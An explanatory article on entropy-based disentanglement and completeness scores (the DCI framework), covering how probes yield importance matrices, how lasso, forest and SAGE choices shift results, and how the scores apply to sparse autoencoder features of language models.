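# Entropy-based disentanglement scores for learned features

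## What does it mean for a learned feature to be disentangled?

Entropy-based disentanglement scores are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how close each part of a neural network's internal representation comes to representing a single concept. To compute them, researchers train small models to predict known concepts from the representation, record which parts of it each prediction relies on, and measure how concentrated that reliance is. The scores come from work on image models, and interpretability researchers have more recently used them to check whether each unit they extract from a language model represents a single concept.

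### Activations, concepts and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. In a language model, each layer produces one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studies a layer with 512 neurons, which produces 512 numbers per token. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance. Training determines what they represent, based on what helps the model predict the next token, so a researcher who wants to know which of them represent the tense of a sentence has to study the trained model.

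Checking whether a feature is disentangled requires sentences with known properties. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a grammar that generates random English sentences and used it to produce 382,459 training sentences. Each has four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science, and "The event was explained in the recent report" is labeled passive, past, neutral and news.

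The concepts in this example are voice, tense, sentiment and domain. A concept here is a labelled property of the input, which older work on images calls a factor of variation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses "concept" more broadly, for any distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. These can include concepts that a network uses but humans have no words for, which a score that depends on labels cannot cover.

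In the literature on disentanglement scores, a feature is one coordinate of a learned representation, such as a single neuron, and whether it matches any concept is left open. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a structure in activation space, such as a direction, that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour tied to it. Their definition already requires a match with a concept, so it doesn't suit scores that test for one. A representation has L features, numbered i = 1 to L, and the data carry labels for K concepts, numbered j = 1 to K. In the sentence example, K is 4.

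A probe connects features to concepts. It is a small supervised model, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict a concept from the features. To probe for tense, for example, a researcher trains the model on the features of many sentences and their tense labels, and it learns one weight per feature. If it then predicts the tense of new sentences correctly, the features contain information about tense. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers probed network layers for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. In 2019 Dalvi and colleagues used a probe's weights to identify the individual neurons that had learned a concept. The entropy scores do much the same, but for every feature and every concept together. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not whether the network uses it, and this known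 limit also applies to the entropy scores.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Neurons often make poor features, even though they are the obvious candidates. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs like these polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts.

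Superposition may not be the only reason neurons have more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues give a toy calculation in which a neuron acquires two meanings without it. Their model has one on-off neuron and receives four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts the next token perfectly for that kind and guesses among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

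A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, in the hope of finding better units. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f₁(x), ..., f_L(x), none of them negative. Its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + ... + f_L(x)d_L

Here b is a constant vector and each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of activations. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the fᵢ(x), and the penalty pushes most of them to zero on each token. The units f₁ to f_L are the SAE's features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the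 reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

If activations are sums of many concept directions, only a few of which are present in any one sentence, then learning one feature per concept is an efficient way to reconstruct them from few active features. A feature that mixed Korean text with HTTP requests would add the wrong material whenever only one of the two was present. This gives some reason to hope for one concept per feature, but the training objective contains no term for voice, tense or any other concept. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, so a one-to-one match with human concepts would be a by-product. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual models, accordingly treats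 the idea that SAE features are "more nearly monosemantic than neurons" as a motivating hypothesis, which one checks by inspecting the inputs that activate each feature most.

### Two ways to miss a one-to-one match

In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) describe an ideal representation in which each concept has one feature, that feature represents no other concept, and any remaining features predict none of the concepts. For the labelled sentences, this would mean one feature each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. A representation can depart from this ideal in two ways, which Eastwood and Williams score separately.

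A feature is entangled when it represents several concepts. For example, a feature might activate more strongly for both the past tense and negative sentiment. Someone who treats it as a tense detector will misread gloomy present-tense sentences as past tense, and turning it up to change the tense may also change the sentiment. The disentanglement score, D, measures how free a representation is of entanglement.

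Feature splitting is the reverse, where one concept is spread over several features. The completeness score, C, measures how far a representation is free of it. Bricken and colleagues, who introduced the term, observed feature splitting when they trained larger SAEs on the same activations. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature covered base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of characters. With 4,096 features there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. The three were all specific to base64, but one preferred letters, one preferred digits, and one responded to strings that encode ordinary text.

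A representation can have features that each respond to one concept and still split a concept across several features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that fires only on apostrophes but not on all of them, because other features cover those in "they'll" and "won't". *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) reports that some neurons capture a single concept and others capture several. It also reports that articles and names of months occupy few neurons, while nouns occupy many.

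A concept can be split across several features without this being a defect. Domain has four values in no particular order, so a sensible representation might keep a separate feature for each, which would look split to anyone who treats domain as one concept. Mueller and colleagues therefore break each concept into yes-or-no variables for one of their measures. Eastwood and Williams raise a related case from images. The angle of an object on a turntable is circular, so a network may need two coordinates, resembling a sine and a cosine, to represent it. Entanglement also depends on the choice of labels. A feature for grim reports of past events is coherent, but it will look entangled to someone who labels tense and sentiment separately.

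Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers usually test features against one concept at a time. Such a test can reveal splitting, for example by showing how many features a probe needs to predict tense, but it cannot reveal entanglement. Suppose a feature's activation is 2 for a past-tense sentence and 0 for a present-tense one, plus 1 if the sentiment is negative. Its value is then 0 or 1 in the present tense and 2 or 3 in the past, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the tenses without error. A researcher who tests the feature only on tense will report a perfect tense detector and miss its dependence on sentiment, which only a test against sentiment labels would reveal.

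Reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly only partly solves the problem. In this example, they would all be past-tense and negative, so a reader could not tell whether the feature was about tense, sentiment or the combination. Comparing the same feature across concepts resolves this ambiguity, provided the concepts vary separately in the data. If nearly every fantasy sentence were negative, a feature for fantasy would predict sentiment too. The artificial grammar helps because it lets the experimenters set how strongly two concepts are correlated.

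### Entropy as a measure of concentration

Such a comparison produces several numbers for each feature, and a score has to combine them into one. Suppose the probes give a feature's share of importance for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and the four shares add up to 1. A feature that matters only for voice has the shares (1, 0, 0, 0), while one that matters equally for all four has (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

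Entropy, a quantity from information theory, tells these two apart by treating the shares as probabilities. Someone draws one of the four concepts at random, with the shares as the odds, and a second person has to find out which by asking yes-or-no questions. With (1, 0, 0, 0) the answer is certain and no question is necessary. With four equal shares it takes two: "Is it voice or tense?", and then one more to decide within the pair. The general formula for shares p₁, ..., p_K is

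H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ... + p_K log₂ p_K)

where a share of zero contributes nothing. Each term weighs how surprising an outcome would be, −log₂ pⱼ, by how often it would occur, so H is the average surprise, in units called bits. For (1, 0, 0, 0) it is 0. For the equal shares it is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, the most that four concepts allow. Dividing H by this maximum puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 turns a measure of spread into a measure of concentration.

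| Shares for voice, tense, sentiment, domain | Entropy in bits | One minus normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 0 |

Entropy suits this job because it is zero only when one concept has all the importance, reaches its maximum only when all shares are equal, and rises whenever some importance moves from a larger share to a smaller one without reversing their order. It also ignores which concept is which, so a pure tense feature scores the same as a pure voice feature. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, and a score of 0.5 does not mean "half pure". Entropy penalises a long tail of small shares quite heavily, so a feature with 70% of its importance on voice and the rest spread evenly scores only 0.32, less than a feature split equally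 between two concepts.

The same calculation can be applied to a single concept, using the share that each feature contributes to predicting it. Low entropy then means that few features carry the concept, so there is little splitting.

### Where the scores came from

Eastwood and Williams proposed the scores for models that learn to represent images without labels. People usually judged such models by looking at their pictures, and Eastwood and Williams wanted to remove the need for human judgment. They tested the scores on 200,000 computer-rendered images of a teapot that varied in five known factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. The labels were exact because the rendering program had set all five factors. Each model described an image with ten coordinates, and Eastwood and Williams trained probes to predict the factors from them. Glorot and colleagues took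 a similar approach in 2011, when they fitted a sparse linear model to text features and compared by eye which features mattered for recognising domain and which for sentiment, two of the concepts in the sentence example above.

Other researchers were proposing rival measures at about the same time. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) observed that no formal definition of disentanglement was widely accepted, though most definitions shared the intuition that a change in one factor should change one coordinate. They trained more than 12,000 image models and used them to compare six measures, including the entropy score. The entropy score belongs to the 2018 framework called DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Informativeness is how accurately the probes predict the concepts.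 In 2023, Eastwood and others extended the framework to DCI-ES, which adds explicitness (how little probe capacity the best prediction takes) and size.

Interpretability researchers then applied the scores to networks they had not trained themselves. Mueller and colleagues used them on SAE features and on the original activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The ratio of features to factors is much higher in this setting. The teapot models had ten coordinates for five factors. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), which used the scores on models of motion perception, had 420 coordinates and, in one of its data sets, 11 factors. The SAEs in *Language Defaults Before Content* have between ten thousand and a hundred thousand features. Ordinary text also has no rendering program that lists everything that varies in it, so a feature can score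 1 on voice, tense, sentiment and domain and still respond to other things that nobody labelled.

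## How does a trained probe yield an importance matrix?

The shares in the examples so far were given. In practice, a researcher has to calculate them from trained probes, and their values depend on the type of probe and on how the researcher measures each feature's contribution to it.

### From labelled examples to a matrix

Eastwood and Williams run every labelled input through the model and record its L feature values alongside its K labels, one per concept. They then train K probes, and probe j uses all L features to predict only concept j. From each trained probe they extract one non-negative importance score per feature. The L scores from probe j form column j of the importance matrix R, so R_ij is how much feature i contributes to predicting concept j. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2023) also requires each column to sum to 1.

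For the labelled sentences, a small matrix with five features might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Voice | Tense | Sentiment | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Feature 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The domain column shows splitting, since features 4 and 5 together carry most of its importance. The row for feature 2 shows entanglement of tense and sentiment. Some papers transpose the matrix. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) puts concepts in the rows and features in the columns, so anyone reusing code should check the orientation.

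Researchers usually split the labelled data into three parts, one to train the probe, one to choose its settings, and one to test how well it predicts. The test score matters for reading R, because the importances of a probe that cannot predict its concept describe very little. Locatello and colleagues train on 10,000 examples and test on 5,000. They find the scores stable at that size but much less stable with 100 examples. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) find that D needs about 500 examples to stabilise and has wide confidence intervals below 200. Both groups worked with small representations, and a sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features probably needs more data.

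### The weights of a lasso

The simplest probe is linear. A lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the size of its weights. For concept j, with label y_j and feature values f_1, ..., f_L, training picks the weights that minimise

½ · average of (y_j − w_1j f_1 − ... − w_Lj f_L)² + α (|w_1j| + ... + |w_Lj|)

and the importance is R_ij = |w_ij|. The sign drops out because a feature that falls in the past tense is as useful to the probe as one that rises. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, more of them as α grows. Eastwood and Williams choose the α with the lowest prediction error on the validation data.

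These weights measure importance only if all features are on the same scale. If one feature ranges from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, and both contribute equally to a prediction, the first needs a weight a hundred times smaller and so looks a hundred times less important. The penalty also favours features with large values, because they can make the same contribution with smaller weights. Eastwood and Williams therefore standardise every feature and label first, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A feature that never activates on the labelled data has a standard deviation of zero, so the researcher has to leave it out.

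Standardising doesn't remove the other biases. A linear probe misses nonlinear relationships and can find structure in noise. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) trained probes on 20,000 examples to predict eight concepts from eight unrelated random features. A random forest gave scores near 0, as it should, but a lasso gave both D and C above 0.3. The lasso's weights were useless for prediction, but some were larger than others, and the scores depend only on relative size. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar effect when there are many features for the number of examples, because the penalty removes most of the features and leaves a few by chance.

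A less obvious problem is that a linear probe may give weight to a feature only to cancel out part of another feature. Take the entangled feature from the previous section, whose activation is 2 for past tense plus 1 for negative sentiment, and add a pure tense feature that is 1 in the past tense and 0 otherwise. The best linear formula for negative sentiment is the entangled feature minus twice the pure one, because the subtraction removes the tense. If half the sentences are past, half are negative and the two are independent, the standardised weights for sentiment are about 2.24 and −2 when the penalty is very small. The pure tense feature therefore gets 47% of the sentiment column, although it contains no information about sentiment.

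The scores are then backwards. With four concepts, the pure feature scores about 0.55 and the entangled one scores 1, because the probe for tense never uses the entangled feature. A forest does better. Either feature can separate the tenses with one threshold, so the two split the importance in the tense column. The entangled feature also gets most of the importance in the sentiment column, so it is scored as entangled.

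### Splits in trees

A decision tree predicts a concept through a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold. Each question splits the examples that reach it into two groups. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Forests can model nonlinear relationships, and rescaling a feature doesn't affect them because it only moves the thresholds.

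There are two common ways to read importances from a forest. Eastwood and Williams define a feature's importance as the fraction of splits that use it. Eastwood et al., Carbonneau et al. and Mueller et al. use the decrease in impurity. For a concept with several possible values, the usual measure of impurity is the Gini index, 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + ...), where each p is the proportion of one value in a group. It is 0 when all examples in the group have the same value. A feature's importance is the sum of the drops in impurity at the splits that use it, each weighted by the number of examples that pass through the split.

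The two can differ greatly. Suppose that, of 1,000 sentences, half are in the past tense and half are in the present tense. The first split uses feature 1 and produces two groups of 500, each 98% pure. Two further splits, one in each group, use feature 2 to separate out the remaining misclassified sentences.

| | Share of splits | Share of impurity decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 33% | 92% |
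| Feature 2 | 67% | 8% |

Counting splits gives the feature that separates the last 20 sentences twice the credit of the one that sorted the other 980. Impurity reduction seems better for this purpose, but it is biased toward features with many distinct values. Trees normally compute it on the training data, and these features offer more thresholds to try, one of which may separate the training examples by luck.

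Deeper trees make this worse. A tree that grows until it fits every training example splits on noise, and each of those splits gives a little importance to an unrelated feature. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that a forest without proper tuning underestimates both D and C for this reason. They still judge the forest version of the framework the best all-round measure they tested, though it was by far the slowest to compute.

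Gradient-boosted trees are a third option. Training adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors the previous ones left. Locatello and colleagues use the default settings of the scikit-learn library and take the importances from the fitted model. The defaults are 100 trees with at most three levels of splits, which allows seven splits per tree and 700 in total for a two-valued concept. This is more than enough for their models, which have ten features. In an SAE with 16,384 features, 700 splits can use at most 700 features, so more than 95% of the concept's column would be zero whatever the features represented. Columns this sparse would overlap very little even if the splits were chosen at random, and a feature that appears in only one column scores 1.

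*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) makes the same point with a simplified calculation. It assumes that boosted trees give zero importance to every feature beyond a fixed limit, and derives an expected D of 30.7% with three features and 99.9% with 1,000. The exact values shouldn't be given much weight, because the first is 1 − ln 2, the score for an even split between two concepts when entropy is computed with natural logarithms and not normalised. But the rise in D with the number of features makes comparisons between representations of different sizes unsafe.

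### Two copies of one feature

Lassos and forests differ most clearly when two features are identical. Suppose features 1 and 2 both equal the tense label exactly, after standardising. The lasso's prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, and so does the penalty as long as neither weight is negative, so every non-negative split of the same sum is equally good. The usual fitting algorithm starts from zero and adjusts one weight at a time. It raises w₁ to 1 − α, which leaves too little error to justify any weight on feature 2. After column normalisation, the feature fitted first has importance 1 and the other has 0. If one copy is slightly noisy, the lasso puts all the weight on the clean one.

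In a forest, the two copies are equally good at every split, so the training algorithm picks one at random. Over many trees, each copy gets about half the importance.

Carbonneau and colleagues tested this on representations with eight features. One had two identical features for each of four concepts, and another had four identical features for each of two concepts. A third represented each of four angles by its sine and cosine.

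| Representation | D, lasso | D, forest | C, lasso | C, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies per concept | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Four copies per concept | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Sine and cosine per concept | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The lasso gives perfect completeness in every row, although no concept is represented by just one feature. The forest's values are close to what an even division of importance would give. With eight features, the maximum entropy is 3 bits. Two equal shares have an entropy of 1 bit, which makes C about 0.67, and four equal shares have 2 bits, which makes it about 0.33. So a lasso can hide feature splitting completely when the split features are near-copies. If the features divide a concept into distinct parts, as the base64 features do, the lasso needs all of them, and the splitting lowers the completeness score.

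Both answers describe their probes correctly, since the lasso uses one copy and the forest uses both. But the question was about the representation, and the forest's answer is more useful for that.

### Measures that work for any probe

A neural network used as a probe has no single weight or split count per feature. One alternative is permutation importance, which doesn't require looking inside the probe. It shuffles one feature's values among the sentences and measures how much the probe's performance drops. The probe needs no retraining, but the researcher has to run it again for each feature. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* combines permutation importance with ordinary linear regression to try to make the scores less sensitive to modelling choices that had strongly affected them.

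The choice of importance measure changes the disentanglement score even when the probe is fixed. For a linear regression on standardised features, shuffling feature i raises the expected squared error by 2w_i². Permutation importance is therefore proportional to the square of the weight, which gives larger weights a larger share than absolute weights would. Suppose feature 1 has a weight of 0.8 for tense and 0.4 for sentiment, feature 2 has the reverse, and both have zero weight for voice and domain. With absolute weights, each feature's shares are 67% and 33% and its score is 0.54. With permutation importance, the shares are 80% and 20% and the score is 0.64.

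Permutation importance can underrate redundant features. If a probe predicts tense perfectly by majority vote over three identical features, shuffling any one of them changes nothing because the other two still outvote it, so all three get an importance of zero. Performance can also improve slightly by chance after a shuffle, which gives a negative importance. Entries in R can't be negative, so the researcher has to decide how to handle these values.

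SAGE (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) deals with redundancy by removing features in groups. It replaces the missing features with values drawn from the data and averages the probe's resulting predictions. Starting with no features, it reveals them one at a time in a random order and records how much the probe's loss falls at each step. A feature's importance is its average contribution over all possible orders. This average is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The contributions always add up to the total fall in loss.

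In the majority-vote example, SAGE gives each of the three features a third of the credit, because they are interchangeable. With two copies of a feature and a linear probe that puts a weight of ½ on each, whichever copy is added first reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.25, and the other removes the rest. Averaged over both orders, each gets 0.5. If the probe is a lasso that uses only the first copy, SAGE gives that copy all the credit, because filling in values this way measures what the probe uses. SAGE therefore can't undo an arbitrary choice between copies made in training.

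A large representation has too many possible feature orders to average over them all, so in practice one averages over a random sample. Eastwood and colleagues use SAGE this way for neural network probes. They point out that a feature may help on some examples and hurt on others, and so get an importance near zero even though the probe uses it. This is a problem for the claims about identifiability that they attach to a perfect score.

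### Concepts with more than two values

In Mueller and colleagues' sentences, voice and tense have two values each, sentiment has three, and domain has four. One approach is to train a separate yes-or-no probe for each value, so that "science or not" and "news or not" each get a column. The other is to train one multinomial probe, which outputs a probability for every value of the concept, and give the concept a single column. Mueller and colleagues use the first approach for the mean correlation coefficient (the average correlation between each concept and its best-matching feature) and the second for R.

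A forest can directly predict a concept with any number of values, so it yields one importance per feature. A linear multinomial probe has a separate weight for each combination of feature and value, so getting one importance per feature requires combining the weights, for instance by summing their absolute values. Separate yes-or-no probes avoid that step, but their training data is imbalanced because only a quarter of the sentences belong to any one domain. Mueller and colleagues discard examples from the larger class until the two are equal in size.

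The choice also affects the scores. Giving each sentiment and each domain its own column turns four columns into nine: one each for voice and tense, three for sentiment and four for domain. Suppose the only feature about sentiment is −1 for negative sentences, 0 for neutral ones and 1 for positive ones. With a single sentiment column, it scores 1. With separate columns, it is equally important for three of the nine, and its score falls to 0.5.

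For domain, the effect is reversed. If the representation keeps one feature for each value, all four features score 1 for disentanglement under either approach, but completeness is perfect only when each value has its own column. A low C for domain under a multinomial probe may therefore be harmless. For an ordered concept like sentiment, a researcher could also assign the numbers −1, 0 and 1 and use a regression, which assumes that neutral lies exactly halfway between negative and positive.

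### The teapot experiment of 2018

Eastwood and Williams ran their experiment with two kinds of probe, which gave the first evidence of how much the choice of probe matters. For their 200,000 teapot images, each 64 by 64 pixels, they drew the five factors independently and uniformly. They removed the reddish teapots seen from above so that they could later test the models on new combinations of factors. That left 142,927 images for training and 17,854 each for validation and testing.

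The experiment compared four models, each with ten features. Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the pixels vary most. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that encodes an image as a few noisy numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A β-VAE is a VAE with a stronger penalty on how much information those numbers carry. InfoGAN learns to generate images from random inputs and is trained to make those inputs recoverable from the images. The probes were either lassos, with absolute weights used as importances, or forests of ten trees, with split counts used instead. The error in the table is the root-mean-square prediction error, scaled so that always guessing the average gives 1.

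| Model | D, lasso | D, forest | C, lasso | C, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Every disentanglement score is 0.16 to 0.24 higher with the forest than with the lasso. InfoGAN ranks first and PCA last with both probes, but InfoGAN's lead over the β-VAE shrinks from 0.09 with the lasso to 0.01 with the forest. InfoGAN also has the lowest prediction error of the four methods with the lasso, but with the forest it has the highest error of the three neural networks.

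The horizontal viewing angle accounts for some of this, because it is circular and a linear probe fits circular factors badly. On the β-VAE, the error for this factor is 0.80 with the lasso, not much better than guessing the average, and 0.18 with the forest. The lasso's column for the angle therefore comes from a probe that mostly failed to predict it, but that column still counts toward the disentanglement scores.

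The experiment is a limited test of probes because it changed the probe and the importance measure together, so it can't separate their effects. Eastwood and Williams also report a single figure per model, with no spread over repeated training runs, and that spread can be large. When Locatello and colleagues later trained the same kinds of model 50 times with different random seeds, the training method and its main setting together explained only 59% of the variation in scores, on average across measures and data sets, and the seed accounted for the rest. A lead of 0.09 might therefore disappear if the models were retrained, whichever probe was used.

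### Later tests of the choice of probe

Locatello and colleagues tested how the choice of matrix affects the results when the entropy formula stays the same. For a large set of trained image models, they computed R from boosted trees, from the mutual information between each feature and each concept (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), and from linear classifiers that each used only one feature. They then ranked the models by the scores from each matrix. The rankings generally differed, by an amount that depended on the data set. Which concepts appeared most entangled within a single model also depended on the matrix. Locatello and colleagues still recommend the entropy formula, with boosted trees or mutual information, and ideally with both.

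The methods disagree partly because they handle duplicate features differently. Mutual information and single-feature classifiers score each feature separately, so two identical features each get the full importance score. The original method trains its probes on all the features together, so the importance may be split between the duplicates or go mostly to one of them.

Eastwood and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They scored several representations of MPI3D, a set of about a million photographs of a robotic arm, labelled for seven factors. They used three kinds of probe: neural networks, linear probes on random wave-like transformations of the features (random Fourier features), and forests of 100 decision trees. They computed importances with SAGE for the first two and with the Gini index for the forests.

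| Representation | D, neural network | D, random Fourier features | D, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels plus noise | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| True labels, evenly mixed | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained image network | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.84 |

The probes agree to within 0.07 on the first four representations, which have ten features or fewer. For the pretrained network, with 512 features, and the raw images, with thousands of pixel values, the choice of probe changes the conclusion. The β-VAE scores about twice as high as the raw pixels when the probe is a neural network, but less than half as high when it is a forest. The pixel scores of 0.22 and 0.37 both use SAGE, so the difference between them must come from the probe. The increase to 0.84 could come from the forest, the Gini index or both.

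Raw pixels are unlikely to be a well-disentangled representation of a robotic arm. They probably score high with the forest because neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable, so the forest can predict each factor from its own small set of pixels and rarely needs the same pixel for two factors. Some pixels may also depend on only one factor, such as the background colour. Size doesn't always cause trouble, though. On Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, the pixels again score highest with the forest, but the range is narrower, from 0.32 to 0.53, and the pretrained network's three scores lie within 0.04 of each other.

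Joshi and colleagues add an example in which one concept is the cube of another, and a lasso and boosted trees give different scores to the same perfect representation. Carbonneau and colleagues note that probe-based measures involve more design choices than others and are more likely to vary between implementations. They advise running a measure several times on the same representation and reporting the spread.

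In number of features, SAEs are much closer to the raw pixels than to the β-VAE. Mueller and colleagues use impurity-based importances for SAEs, so the SAEs' disentanglement scores could be inflated, as the forest tends to give large representations inflated scores. They also measure informativeness with linear probes, so the accuracy they report comes from a different kind of probe than the one used to compute R.

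## How is the importance matrix normalised and turned into scores?

Turning an importance matrix R into scores takes only division, logarithms and averages, but published versions of the calculation scale R differently at the start and average the results differently at the end. These choices can matter as much as the choice of probe. One small matrix below scores 0.91 for disentanglement under one convention and 0.31 under another.

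### The formulas for D and C

Disentanglement comes from the rows of R. Dividing each entry of row i by the row's total turns the importances of feature i into shares:

P_ij = R_ij / (R_i1 + R_i2 + ... + R_iK)

This step is row normalisation. The score of feature i is one minus the entropy of its shares:

D_i = 1 + P_i1 log_K P_i1 + ... + P_iK log_K P_iK

The logarithm of a share is never positive, so no term can raise the score above 1. Taking logarithms to base K divides the entropy by its maximum, so K equal shares have an entropy of 1. With natural logarithms, a feature that matters equally for all four concepts would score 1 − ln 4, or −0.39, instead of 0.

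The overall score is a weighted average of the D_i. The weight of a feature is its part of all the importance in the matrix:

ρ_i = (total of row i) / (total of R)

D = ρ_1 D_1 + ρ_2 D_2 + ... + ρ_L D_L

Completeness comes from the columns in the same way. Dividing each entry by its column's total gives the share that each feature contributes to predicting concept j, and the entropy of those shares gives the score:

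Q_ij = R_ij / (R_1j + R_2j + ... + R_Lj)

C_j = 1 + Q_1j log_L Q_1j + ... + Q_Lj log_L Q_Lj

The base is now L, because a concept can be spread over up to L features. The overall C is usually the unweighted mean of the C_j.

Eastwood and Williams introduced the formulas for D_i, C_j and D. To check the scores by eye, they draw R as a Hinton diagram, a grid in which larger squares mean greater importance. A feature is disentangled if its row has one large square, and a concept is complete if its column does. In an ideal representation, every column has one large square, no two of these squares share a row, and any remaining rows are blank.

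### A worked example

The table shows an example with four features and three concepts, using invented importances that already sum to 1 in each column. The last three columns and the bottom row show the results of the calculation.

| | Tense | Sentiment | Domain | Row total | Weight ρ_i | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
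| Feature 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Feature 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.68 |
| C_j | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.54 | | | |

Feature 1 matters only for tense, so it scores 1. Feature 2 has a row total of 0.6, which makes its shares 0 for tense, 0.83 for sentiment and 0.17 for domain. With three concepts the logarithms are to base 3, and the entropy is 0.83 × 0.166 + 0.17 × 1.63, or about 0.41. Its score is therefore 0.59. Feature 3 has the same row and the same score. Feature 4 has shares of 0.11 for tense and 0.89 for domain, and scores 0.68. The weighted average is

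D = 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.68 ≈ 0.74

The logarithms are to base 4 because there are four features. The tense column has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.23 and its score is 0.77. Two features share sentiment equally, which gives half the maximum entropy for four features and a score of 0.50. Domain has shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and scores 0.54. The mean of the three scores is about 0.60.

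Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable here, and this duplication lowers C but not D. If a single feature with the row (0, 1, 0.2) replaced them, it would have the same shares and the same D_i, and D would stay at 0.74. Small shares also lower completeness. One feature has 80% of the importance for domain, yet domain's completeness is barely higher than that of sentiment, which is split evenly between two features.

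### Why the average is weighted

The weights keep the score from penalising dead features, which contribute nothing to predicting any labelled concept. When there are more features than concepts, even the ideal representation has dead features, so penalising them would penalise the ideal representation.

A dead feature has a row of zeros, so its shares are zero divided by zero and D_i is undefined. Whoever writes the code has to choose a value. The choice does not affect the weighted average, because a dead feature's weight is zero, but it can largely determine the plain mean. Suppose the representation in the worked example had 12 more features, all dead. The weighted D would still be 0.74. The plain mean of the D_i, which is 0.72 for the original four features, would become 0.18 if the code assigned dead features a score of 0, or 0.93 if it assigned them 1.

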